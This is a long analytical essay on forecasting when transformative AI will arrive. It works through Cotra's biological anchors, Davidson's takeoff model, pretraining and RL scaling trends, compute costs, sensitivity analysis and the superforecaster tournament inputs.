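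Ord's argument that developers were running out of options assumed that progress in pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's data support this up to the end of 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's pretraining was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. But Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, by 0.156 a year instead of 0.022. At the new rate, the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 would take a little over two months. Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of test data. If the acceleration is real, developers have a second way to make progress, and according to the joint law in chess,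 better pretraining should also raise the returns to RL.

### Will more environments be enough?

Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *How Does Claude 4 Think?* (2025) that RL could bring language models to the reliability and performance of human experts, given the right feedback loop. He added that the evidence was conclusive only for competitive programming and mathematics.

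Dwarkesh Patel thinks language models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and he doubts that they have become much better at learning from little data. By his estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 50,000 to over a million times as many. RL adds to the need for data because experts have to write examples and grading rules for each skill. He compares this to a student who needs hundreds of professors and millions of exercises to learn to format a document.

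One reply is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Dwarkesh Patel answers that the genome is far too small to hold a trained network's parameters. He puts it at 3 gigabytes (four times Cotra's figure), while leading models take up terabytes. Another reply is that people also learn from what they see and touch. Including the senses might raise the count to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but people born blind or deaf develop the same general intelligence from much less sensory data.

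If the Chinchilla equation holds, a larger network would not solve the problem either. The equation is L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the model's size and D is the amount of training data. When a and b are equal, a model trained with the best balance of size and data has as much avoidable error from its limited size as from its limited data. An infinitely large network would remove the first error, so the second could double without making the model worse. With an exponent of 0.35, the data could then shrink by a factor of 2^(1/0.35), or about 7. Dwarkesh Patel puts the factor at about 10, which is also far too small to close a gap of 50,000.

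The optimists can accept all of this, and *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out their case. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so training can be extremely wasteful and still pay for itself. Users care about how well the finished model learns within a session, and that has been improving. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a model with a large enough working memory might keep six months of experience in it, with no change to its parameters.

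Even without much transfer between skills, the compute might be affordable. If a set of tasks for each of 1,000 skills cost $12 million, as much as one pass through DeepSeek's coding tasks at Mechanize's prices, the total would be $12 billion. Poor sample efficiency is a much greater obstacle in work that nobody can repeat thousands of times, or that changes before training ends. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the economy's work is like that, and whether skill at repeatable tasks transfers to it. Dwarkesh Patel thinks even software engineers regularly face problems far from anything in the training data.

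### Skipping pretraining

A few researchers would prefer to train AI without human text. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of RL, argued in 2025 that AI was entering an "era of experience", in which systems would learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Silver has since left DeepMind and founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this idea. The precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without human games.

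Shen and colleagues consider this approach impractical for language models so far, because an untrained network almost never earns a reward. Their chess notation has 81 symbols and uses four for each move, so a network that picked symbols at random would produce a given move once in 43 million tries. It would solve a puzzle that takes three moves about once in 10^23 tries. Answers in ordinary language are longer and use a vocabulary about a thousand times larger.

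AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem because it chose only among legal moves and played against itself. Every game of Go has a winner, and an opponent of equal strength keeps the success rate near 50%, where each result carries the most information. Scientific research and office work have no built-in opponent. To train a network for them from scratch, developers have to find a series of tasks that starts easy enough for an untrained network and gets harder as the network improves.

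Researchers have made some progress in predicting how much compute RL from scratch would need. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained networks on StarPilot and on Craftax, a survival game. They rated the networks by comparing their scores on the same set of game levels, as if each pair had played a match. The ratings rose steadily with compute, and small runs predicted the results of runs up to 100 times larger. The best model size grew as compute to the power of about 0.44, close to the 0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text.

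The largest run used 10^19 FLOP and reached 54% of the maximum score on Craftax, a record. But at some compute budgets on Craftax, the best network got smaller as the budget increased. Zheng and colleagues link this to a known problem in RL, in which a network that improves at one part of a task collects less experience of the other parts and stops improving at them. They conclude that scaling laws probably don't exist for every environment. An investor in a company that skips pretraining therefore can't assume that the cost of a large run can be predicted from small experiments.

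## How are operations turned into dollars and dates?

A forecaster converts operations into dollars by dividing the number of operations by how many a dollar buys, which depends on the chip, how well the developer uses it, and whether the developer rents or owns it. Estimating a date takes more guesswork, because the forecaster has to predict how fast spending will grow and how fast chips and algorithms will improve.

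### What a dollar buys

For a rented chip,

FLOP per dollar = top speed × share of top speed used × 3,600 ÷ price per hour.

Nvidia's H100 went on sale in 2022, and analysts still use it as a unit to measure newer hardware. Its top speed is about 10^15 FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common choice for training, but no large run reaches that speed. Cotra assumed in 2020 that developers achieve a third of a chip's top speed, and in 2022 she raised this to about half, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. At 40% of top speed, an H100 performs 0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600 = 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. Rental prices vary a good deal between contracts, but at a round $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 7 × 10^17 FLOP. Nvidia's newer B200 is a little over twice as fast, so it is better value if it rents for less than about $4.50 an hour.

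Cotra's 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2020 comes from the same kind of calculation. Her reference chip was Nvidia's V100, which rented for about $1 an hour and has a top speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s. At a third of that speed, it performs 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

By 2022 she thought this was too low for three reasons. The A100 was two to three times as powerful as the V100, large companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and developers were using their chips more efficiently. Together these corrections multiply the figure by 6 to 13.5. She raised her forecast for 2025 from about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar to 3.8 × 10^18.

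Buying an H100 for $30,000, instead of renting it, and running it for four years at 40% of its top speed gives 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, excluding electricity, networking and buildings. If the forecaster assumes the chip runs at top speed, the figure is 4.2 × 10^18, about six times the rental figure for the same chip.

The cost of an operation also depends on its numerical precision. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. On Nvidia's Rubin chips the gain is 4.4-fold, as the forecaster Vladimir Nesov points out in a LessWrong discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A developer that can train in 8-bit arithmetic therefore gets far more FLOP for the same money, though each operation is less precise.

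The table converts three amounts of training compute using the H100 figures.

| Training compute | Rental cost | H100s needed to finish in three months | Price of those chips | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | 32,000 | $1 billion | 1 month |
| 10^28 FLOP | $14 billion | 3.2 million | $96 billion | 8 years |
| 10^31 FLOP | $14 trillion | 3.2 billion | $96 trillion | 7,900 years |

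A large AI company can easily afford the first run. The second would cost most of the $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on compute for research and development in 2026. The third, Cotra's median for a brain-sized network with quick feedback, is unaffordable at current prices, so any forecast that includes it depends on future progress.

### From a requirement to a date

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy writes the compute available for the largest training run as

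effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × software.

"Software" here means the gain from better algorithms since some base year. If the algorithms of 2025 need a tenth as much compute as those of 2020 to reach the same result, a FLOP in 2025 counts as ten FLOPs in 2020. This definition is convenient because it treats better algorithms as equivalent to more chips, but some improvements don't behave that way. The transformer, for example, has a larger advantage over older designs in large networks than in small ones, so no single multiplier describes it.

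If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the waiting time is

years = log(required compute ÷ compute today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and the cost to double every two years until 2040. After that, spending would grow at about 3% a year, along with the economy. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years. Algorithmic progress would be slower for hypotheses in which training needs little compute to begin with, because there is less room for improvement.

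The next table follows these assumptions, with three years as the halving time for algorithms.

| Year | Spending on the largest run | FLOP per dollar | Physical FLOP | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Effective FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 3 | 10^27 |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 3 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^30 | 100 | 5 × 10^32 |
| 2050 | $240 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 10^32 | 1,000 | 10^35 |

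On this path, the largest run passes 3 × 10^34 FLOP in about 2048. That is the median requirement under Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis. Her model repeats the comparison for the full range of requirements and, for each year, adds up the probabilities of those that are affordable. It gives a 46% chance that enough compute will be available by 2050.

Developers can also get more compute from the same chips by training for longer. This can add to growth for a while, but not indefinitely, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. Suppose these improve together at a continuous rate g. Then a run of length L that has to end on a given day yields effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. With Cotra's price trend alone, g is 0.28 a year and the best length is 3.6 years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each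 year, g is 1.38 and the best length is under nine months.

### Davidson's model

Davidson kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements but changed how quickly effective compute grows. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes two main changes.

In his model, progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much people spend on research. From past data, he estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produces roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar, while the same increase for software research produces only 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If cumulative spending on software research grows 25% a year, software efficiency therefore grows about 31% a year. He expects investors to "wake up" when AI can do about 6% of the economy's tasks, weighted by value. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest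 training run then triples each year until it reaches a cap.

His other change is to let AI speed up research before AGI arrives. Suppose that AI can do half of all research tasks. People can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles the output if AI merely keeps pace. If AI does far more of its own tasks than people could, output rises further, though the tasks that still need people hold it back. With a share x of the tasks automated, Davidson's best guess is a speed-up between

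1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³.

The gain is 1.25 to 2 times for a fifth of the tasks and 2 to 8 times for half. It is smaller in the full model because some research also needs equipment. In software research, the equivalent bottleneck is compute for experiments.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks after training with 10^32 effective FLOP and all of them with 10^36. That increase would take about 12 years with human investment alone. Automation shortens it to about five, because each improvement in AI speeds up the research that leads to the next. The median date for AGI across many simulations with different inputs is 2043, ten years before the median from Cotra's model. Davidson attributes about six of those years to automation and two to faster growth in spending. The evidence for these effects is thin, and he calls his figure for the equipment bottleneck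 a wild guess.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that Epoch AI's later GATE model also took its training requirement from Cotra's method and modelled the automation of research.

### How the 2020 forecasts of spending and price turned out

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and price and badly wrong on algorithms.

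The first part holds up well for 2025. Cotra's forecast of a $1 billion run at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar implies 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the final training run of GPT-4.5, released early that year, cost about $400 million, which buys 3 × 10^26 FLOP at the H100 rental figure. Cotra overestimated the spending and underestimated the FLOP per dollar, both by about a factor of two, so the errors nearly cancelled.

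Other forecasters did worse with more recent information. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar reports that their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and that many had simply estimated the current cost and added a modest increase. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost over $100 million. The superforecasters also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after 2024.

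The accuracy of the price forecasts depends on how price is measured. Hadshar found that Epoch AI's 2023 estimate of FLOP per dollar was already above both the superforecasters' figure for 2024 (7 × 10^17) and Cotra's revised figure for 2025. Epoch's estimate is probably based on the purchase price of chips, since renting an H100 gives far fewer FLOP per dollar. Measured by rental prices, Cotra's original forecast was closer than her revised one.

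### Algorithmic progress

Cotra's main source on algorithms was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown trained later networks until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that had set a record for recognising objects in photographs, and counted the operations. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the compute required had halved every 16 months, an efficiency improvement of about 70% a year.

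Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress than this. She argued that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test with a clear score, but not for a transformative model, which might also need progress on several separate problems. Her halving times of 2 to 3.5 years correspond to efficiency gains of 22% to 41% a year, or roughly 30%. She said that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input and that many readers would want to change it. Davidson also chose a conservative doubling time for software of 2.5 years, although most of the measurements he had seen were between one and two years.

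Later estimates for language models are much higher. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives threefold a year, though it also cites a range of tenfold every two to five years, and threefold a year is at the fast end of that range. On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between her 30% a year and threefold. The rest comes from the difference between image classifiers in the 2010s and language models in the 2020s. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet was easy by 2019 and researchers had already found most of the savings, while the hardest tasks still left a lot of room for improvement.

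The superforecasters, who were asked only about image classifiers, expected that the compute needed would halve every 1.6 years between 2024 and 2030. This was the only input on which they expected faster progress than Cotra did, though the questions were not really comparable.

### Two sets of growth figures

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. He draws on a 2025 LessWrong update of Davidson's model and calls the update's author John Crox. The update puts expected growth at 2.5-fold a year and actual growth at 12-fold.

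The two measured figures are nearly the same. Both use Epoch AI's data and assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Alexander multiplies this by 3.6 for growth in physical compute, while the update assumes that physical compute grows fourfold to fivefold a year and rounds the product to 12.

The forecasts differ more because they describe different things. The 2.5 comes from the starting settings of Davidson's online model. In it, the share of world output spent on chips grows by 19% a year, the share of those chips used for the largest run by 55%, and the world economy by 3%. Together these give a factor of 1.9 a year. Software adds a factor of about 1.2, and slowly improving chips account for the rest.

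The 3.6 is harder to trace, and confusingly, Alexander also uses that number for the measured growth of physical compute. Cotra's inputs imply a growth rate that falls after 2025. In 2020, she guessed that the largest unpublished run had cost $2 million to $8 million, so reaching $1 billion by 2025 required spending to grow about threefold a year. With cheaper chips and better algorithms, effective compute would grow 4.5- to 6-fold a year until 2025 and 2.4-fold a year afterwards. The average for the 2020s is between 3.3 and 3.8, so 3.6 is a fair summary of her forecast for the decade, while 2.5 is closer to what she expected after 2025.

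In the update to Davidson's model, Epoch AI's growth rates alone move the date only from 2040 to late 2034, though Alexander writes that they bring it to 2030. The rest of the change comes from lowering the requirement for AGI from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. The update gets the lower figure by assuming that the best models of late 2024 had about 10^27 effective FLOP and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, then extrapolating to 100% with Davidson's scale. Unlike the growth rates, which are measured, the 2.5% is a judgement, and the update gives it a range of 1% to 10%. Correcting Cotra's mistake about algorithms therefore explains only part of the move to 2030.

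### Models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

Newer evidence suggests that even threefold a year may be too low. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single scale to compare models that were never run on the same test. They estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, which they consider higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. Because this rate is measured from test scores, it also includes gains from better training data, which raises scores without extra compute.

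In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some of the most capable in the world, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used for Claude and that better algorithms had produced much of the recent gain in capabilities, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The figure covers both pretraining and RL, according to backslashN, which cites McCandlish's posts.

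If GPT-4 used the rumoured 2 × 10^25 FLOP, these models used at most five times as much, more than three years later. Compute therefore grew at most about 1.6-fold a year, far below the four- to fivefold in Epoch AI's data. This compares two companies, however, and the largest Claude models may be exceptions. Nesov thinks the statement is compatible with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more, perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Capabilities did not grow more slowly in those years, so if physical compute grew less than people thought, algorithms must have contributed more. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithms' share of overall progress at perhaps 60% to 80%. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, threefold annual algorithmic progress would make up 46% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and sixfold would make up 58%.

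Cotra's medians are for the algorithms of 2020, so comparing them with these models requires a conversion.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Total gain, 2020 to 2026 | 10^26 FLOP in 2026, converted to 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra) | 5 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 3-fold | 730 | 7 × 10^28 FLOP |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 47,000 | 5 × 10^30 FLOP |

Without the conversion, a run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundredth of 10^28, the median for Cotra's lifetime hypothesis. Converted at threefold a year, the same run already exceeds that median. At sixfold a year, it is within a factor of two of the short-horizon median, 10^31, but the medium-horizon median, 3 × 10^34, is still thousands of times larger.

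Faster algorithmic progress therefore means that every compute requirement will be met sooner, but also that developers have already used a great deal of effective compute without making the world economy grow ten times faster. This counts against the hypotheses with the lowest requirements, if the conversion to effective compute is sound. It may not be, because nobody has trained a model with 5 × 10^30 FLOP and the algorithms of 2020 to see whether it would match Claude.

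### Spending outside the final run

At the H100 rental price, 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next-generation model, whose pretraining the company postponed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or roughly $2 billion at the same price.

Even so, the final run is a small part of what developers spend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly 17 times the cost of GPT-4.5's final run. The rest went to experiments, other models and answering users' requests. Cotra allowed for part of this by estimating what a company would pay for a whole project and then how much of that would go to the final run.

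Developers also use experiments to find better algorithms, so algorithmic progress costs money. McCandlish stresses that compute remains an important foundation for AI research and development. A developer that runs thousands of small experiments to make its final run ten times cheaper has moved much of the cost to an earlier stage, which estimates of training compute leave out.

Total spending has kept rising quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year by May 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the share was probably still under half even including Google's and Meta's labs.

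These companies' compute has grown faster than the supply of chips because they have taken a larger share of it. If three of them already have a quarter, taking the rest would increase their combined compute at most fourfold. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI also finds that demand for running models is growing much faster than the capacity to meet it. If that continues, rental prices could rise even as chips improve, and a dollar would buy fewer operations than Cotra's steady halving implies.

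## Which inputs move the answer most?

Sensitivity analysis measures how far a model's answer moves when one input changes and the others stay the same. Cotra's formula for training compute, C = F × H × K × P^α, is a product, so it is easiest to analyse after taking logarithms:

log C = log F + log H + log K + α log P.

In base-10 logarithms, each term is a number of orders of magnitude. For the brain-sized case with quick feedback, the sum is 16 + 1.5 + 3.2 + 11.6 = 32.3, or about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which matches the earlier hand calculation.

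### One input at a time

The table starts from that case and changes one input at a time, except for F and P, which change together because Cotra assumes P is a thirtieth of F.

| Input | Change | Orders of magnitude added |
|---|---|---|
| F and P | tenfold | 1.8 |
| K | tenfold | 1.0 |
| H | tenfold | 1.0 |
| H | from 1 second to 10^9 seconds | 9.0 |
| α, with K fixed | from 0.8 to 0.9 | 1.4 |
| α, with K refitted | from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.2 |

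A model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to run, which adds 1 order of magnitude to the training compute, and needs more data, which adds another 0.8. Cotra rounds the total to two orders of magnitude. An error in the brain's speed therefore has nearly twice the effect, on a logarithmic scale, of the same error in H or K.

An input's importance also depends on how wrong it could be. A tenfold change in H affects the answer less than a tenfold change in F, but Cotra considers values of H across nine orders of magnitude plausible. Carlsmith's range for the brain's compute covers four orders of magnitude, which become about seven in training compute.

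The two rows for α differ sixfold because K and α are parameters of the same curve and have to be fitted together. K is the curve's height at P = 1, so raising α with K fixed keeps the curve in place for a network with one parameter but moves it away from all the networks that people have trained.

A better pivot is a size near existing models. If a network with P₀ parameters needs D₀ data points, the formula becomes

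log C = log F + log H + log D₀ + α log(P / P₀).

The effect of α now depends on how much larger the new network is than P₀. With P₀ at a trillion parameters, a brain-sized network is 300 times larger, so raising α by 0.1 adds about 0.2 orders of magnitude (0.1 × 2.5). With K fixed, the same change adds 1.45 orders of magnitude (0.1 × 14.5). Jacob Hilton used the better method in a comment on nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). He calculated that raising α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the compute by ten for a model 100,000 times larger than current ones, which he thought would delay the forecast by a few years.

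For the same reason, Cotra found that uncertainty about α matters less under her genome hypothesis, in which the network has only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. That is close to the size of existing models, so the forecaster does not have to extend the curve far.

### From orders of magnitude to years

The wait in years is the gap in orders of magnitude divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander attributes 3.6-fold yearly growth to the old forecasts and gives 10.7-fold as the measured rate. One order of magnitude takes 1.8 years at the first rate and just under one year at the second. He describes the gap between the models of 2020 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

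The next table applies both rates to Cotra's hypotheses, starting from 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute of the largest models in 2020.

| Hypothesis | Median requirement | Gap in orders of magnitude | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 11.5 | 21 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15 | 27 | 15 |
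| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 18 | 32 | 17 |

A thousandfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by only 5.4 years at the slower growth rate of 3.6-fold a year. An error in the growth rate affects every year of the wait, so it shifts the date most when the requirement is highest. Faster growth also brings the hypotheses' dates closer together. The short- and long-horizon medians are 13 years apart at 3.6-fold growth and seven years apart at 10.7-fold.

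The choice of horizon can move the forecast date as much as the growth rate does. At 3.6-fold growth, moving from the short to the long horizon delays the date by 13 years, while correcting the growth rate brings the medium-horizon date forward by ten. Alexander concludes that the horizon hardly matters compared with growth, noting that keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis barely changes the forecast. That is true of the median, because the other hypotheses lie on both sides of it, but his conclusion is too strong for anyone unsure which hypothesis is right.

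The growth rate combines growth in spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. These factors multiply, so their growth rates add when expressed in orders of magnitude per year. Cotra's rates after 2025 are about 0.15 for spending, 0.12 for FLOP per dollar and 0.10 for algorithmic efficiency, for a total of about 0.37.

If algorithms instead become three times as efficient each year, their contribution rises from 0.10 to 0.48 orders of magnitude per year, and the total doubles to 0.75. Gaining one order of magnitude then takes 1.3 years, down from 2.7. By comparison, her tenfold revision of FLOP per dollar for 2025 is a one-time gain, equal to 2.7 years of growth at her original rate.

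These conversions assume constant growth, but Cotra's model limits growth. According to Epoch AI's guide, prices in the model stop falling after a total improvement of six orders of magnitude, spending on one run cannot exceed 1% of the largest country's GDP, and algorithmic progress has a maximum that differs between hypotheses. If prices and algorithms had both reached their limits and spending grew by 3% a year with the economy, another order of magnitude would take 78 years, so the size of the requirement would again matter a great deal.

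### Changing everything at once

Forecasters use Monte Carlo sampling to estimate how likely each result is, which changing one input at a time doesn't show. A computer draws a random value for each input from its probability distribution, calculates the training compute, then repeats the process. After 100,000 runs, the middle result is the median, and the share of results below 10^30 FLOP is the probability that 10^30 FLOP would be enough. To combine several hypotheses, the computer starts each run by picking one at random, in proportion to its weight.

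The computer must also draw related inputs together. Suppose that F and P are each uncertain by one order of magnitude, measured as a standard deviation. If their errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the resulting uncertainty in C would be

√(1² + 0.8²) = 1.3 orders of magnitude.

When a high F always comes with a high P, the errors add up to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, so a forecaster who draws F and P separately will get a range that is too narrow. Cotra's assumptions rule out the cases in the middle, such as a model with the computation of a very fast brain but the parameters of a very small one.

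Learning the exact value of H would narrow the estimate more than learning the exact model size. If every factor of ten in H between one second and 10^9 seconds is equally likely, H has a standard deviation of 2.6 orders of magnitude. Combining this with the 1.8 from model size gives a total of √(2.6² + 1.8²), or 3.2. Knowing H exactly would reduce the total to 1.8, compared with 2.6 for knowing the model size.

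For the lifetime hypothesis, measuring the brain better would barely narrow the estimate. Cotra multiplies the brain's lifetime computation by a thousand, and she gives that factor a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. She told Filan that the brain's speed is uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude. If that means a standard deviation of two, the total is √(5² + 2²) = 5.4 orders of magnitude, and perfect knowledge of the brain would reduce it only to 5. The biological figure sets the centre of the estimate, but almost all of the spread comes from her judgement about how much worse a machine might learn than a brain does.

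With ranges this wide, the mean and the median can be very far apart. Suppose that each of Cotra's six hypotheses required exactly its median compute, ignoring the 10% probability she assigns to none of them being enough. The median of the mixture is then 3 × 10^34 FLOP, the medium-horizon figure. The mean is about 10^40 FLOP, nearly all of it from the evolution hypothesis. At her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the median cost is $3 × 10^17 and the mean is $10^23, over 300,000 times as much. Removing the evolution hypothesis would cut the mean about 600-fold without changing the median.

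For a single bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of s orders of magnitude,

mean = median × 10^(1.15 × s²).

The mean is 14 times the median when s = 1 and about 20 billion times the median when s = 3. The expected cost in dollars therefore depends mostly on the most expensive cases, which no company would pay for. The median and the probability that the cost falls within a given budget are more informative.

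Some of Cotra's uncertainty does not depend on this calculation. She gives a 10% chance that training would take more compute than evolution used, and assumes that in that case nobody will develop transformative AI this century. Her probability of transformative AI by 2100 therefore cannot exceed 90%, however fast compute grows.

### The tournament's inputs

Other forecasters have tested Cotra's model by replacing her inputs with their own. The largest such test used superforecasters' answers from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar put their median answers into the model but kept Cotra's distribution of training requirements, because the tournament had not asked about it. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question used.

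| Inputs | Enough compute by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | about 2052 |
| Tournament, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Tournament, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Tournament, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Hadshar found that the biggest cause of the difference was how fast spending grows after 2025. The second biggest was how fast the price of compute falls, which the superforecasters expected to take 4.1 years to halve instead of 2.5. They also expected faster algorithmic progress, but not enough to make up for this.

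The result looks puzzling when we add up the growth rates. The superforecasters' rates, in orders of magnitude a year, are 0.04 for spending, 0.07 for prices and 0.19 for algorithms. The total is 0.30, not far below Cotra's 0.37. The superforecasters start from $35 million at 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, in 2024. The medium-horizon median is 9.1 orders of magnitude higher, so constant growth would reach it in 31 years, around 2055.

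The likely explanation is the limit on algorithmic progress. If algorithms can contribute at most three orders of magnitude under this hypothesis, spending and prices have to supply the other 6.1 at only 0.11 orders of magnitude a year, which moves the date to about 2080. The limit would also explain why Hadshar's results hardly changed when she slowed the superforecasters' algorithmic progress, since slower progress would only reach the same limit later.

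A limit of that size would weaken Alexander's claim that correcting Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would have been enough to bring her forecast close to today's. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would gain three orders of magnitude in a little over six years and then stop improving. On Cotra's other assumptions, that would move the medium-horizon date only from about 2048 to 2046, so she would have had to raise the limit as well as the rate to get close to today's forecast.

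Hadshar treats the range from 2065 to after 2100 as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval for the median, which is fair only if optimism about one input always comes with equal optimism about the others. The aggressive case combines the optimistic ends of all three forecasts, each of which had a 5% chance of being exceeded. If the forecasts were independent, the chance of exceeding all three at once would be one in 8,000.

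The superforecasters did not believe these dates. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the median probability they gave to world output growing by more than 15% in a year by then was 3.75%. They presumably rejected the model, its training requirements or both. Some of their inputs were also poor. In a summary quoted by Hadshar, one team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data on chip prices. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article.

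### Growth rates as single numbers

Marius Hobbhahn tried to change as few inputs as possible in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). His main changes were to model size, algorithmic progress and the weights of the hypotheses. He thought a model could be smaller than the brain, because people can't learn in parallel or get more data than one life provides, and may need larger brains to compensate. His best guess was that the model would do about a third as much computation per second as the brain, where Cotra had assumed ten times as much. He also had algorithms halving the compute needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years and gave much less weight to the evolution and genome hypotheses. His one change that pushed the date later was to have compute prices halve every 2.8 years. Together, the changes moved the median year from about 2052 to 2036.

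Most of that shift seems to come from model size. His change in F is 1.5 orders of magnitude, which raises training compute by 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 orders of magnitude. On Cotra's original growth path, this alone moves the medium-horizon date from about 2048 to 2038, and adding his growth rates moves it to about 2035. So a change in the compute requirement can matter more than a change in growth, even though years of growth usually hide such differences.

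A more aggressive version gave a median of 2032, and a version that reflected his overall judgement gave 2041. By December 2023 he favoured the aggressive version's forecast or an earlier one. He had also dropped his pessimism about chip prices, because he had based it on the speed of 32-bit arithmetic, but developers were training in lower precision on specialised hardware that was improving faster.

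*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports the same median, 2036, for a similar model from Epoch AI that estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. The agreement is weak support for that year because Epoch AI's default inputs only extend past trends, and its staff did not present the result as their own forecast.

Hobbhahn's most important criticism was that Cotra gave training requirements a very wide distribution but used single values for how fast prices fall and algorithms improve. He argued that this made the model overconfident, and that both rates should be distributions that change over time. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes the same objection but forecasts slower progress in hardware and therefore later dates. In reply, one reader pointed out that adding uncertainty also raises the chance of transformative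 AI by 2030.

The wait is the compute gap divided by the yearly growth rate, so uncertainty about the rate stretches the late end of the forecast more than the early end. With a gap of 12 orders of magnitude and a central rate of 0.6 a year, the wait is 20 years. Doubling the rate shortens it by 10 years, while halving the rate lengthens it by 20. The growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms may also be correlated, because if AI looks profitable, companies spend more on training runs, chips and researchers who improve algorithms. If the rates do rise together, sampling them independently would understate the chance of very early and very late dates.

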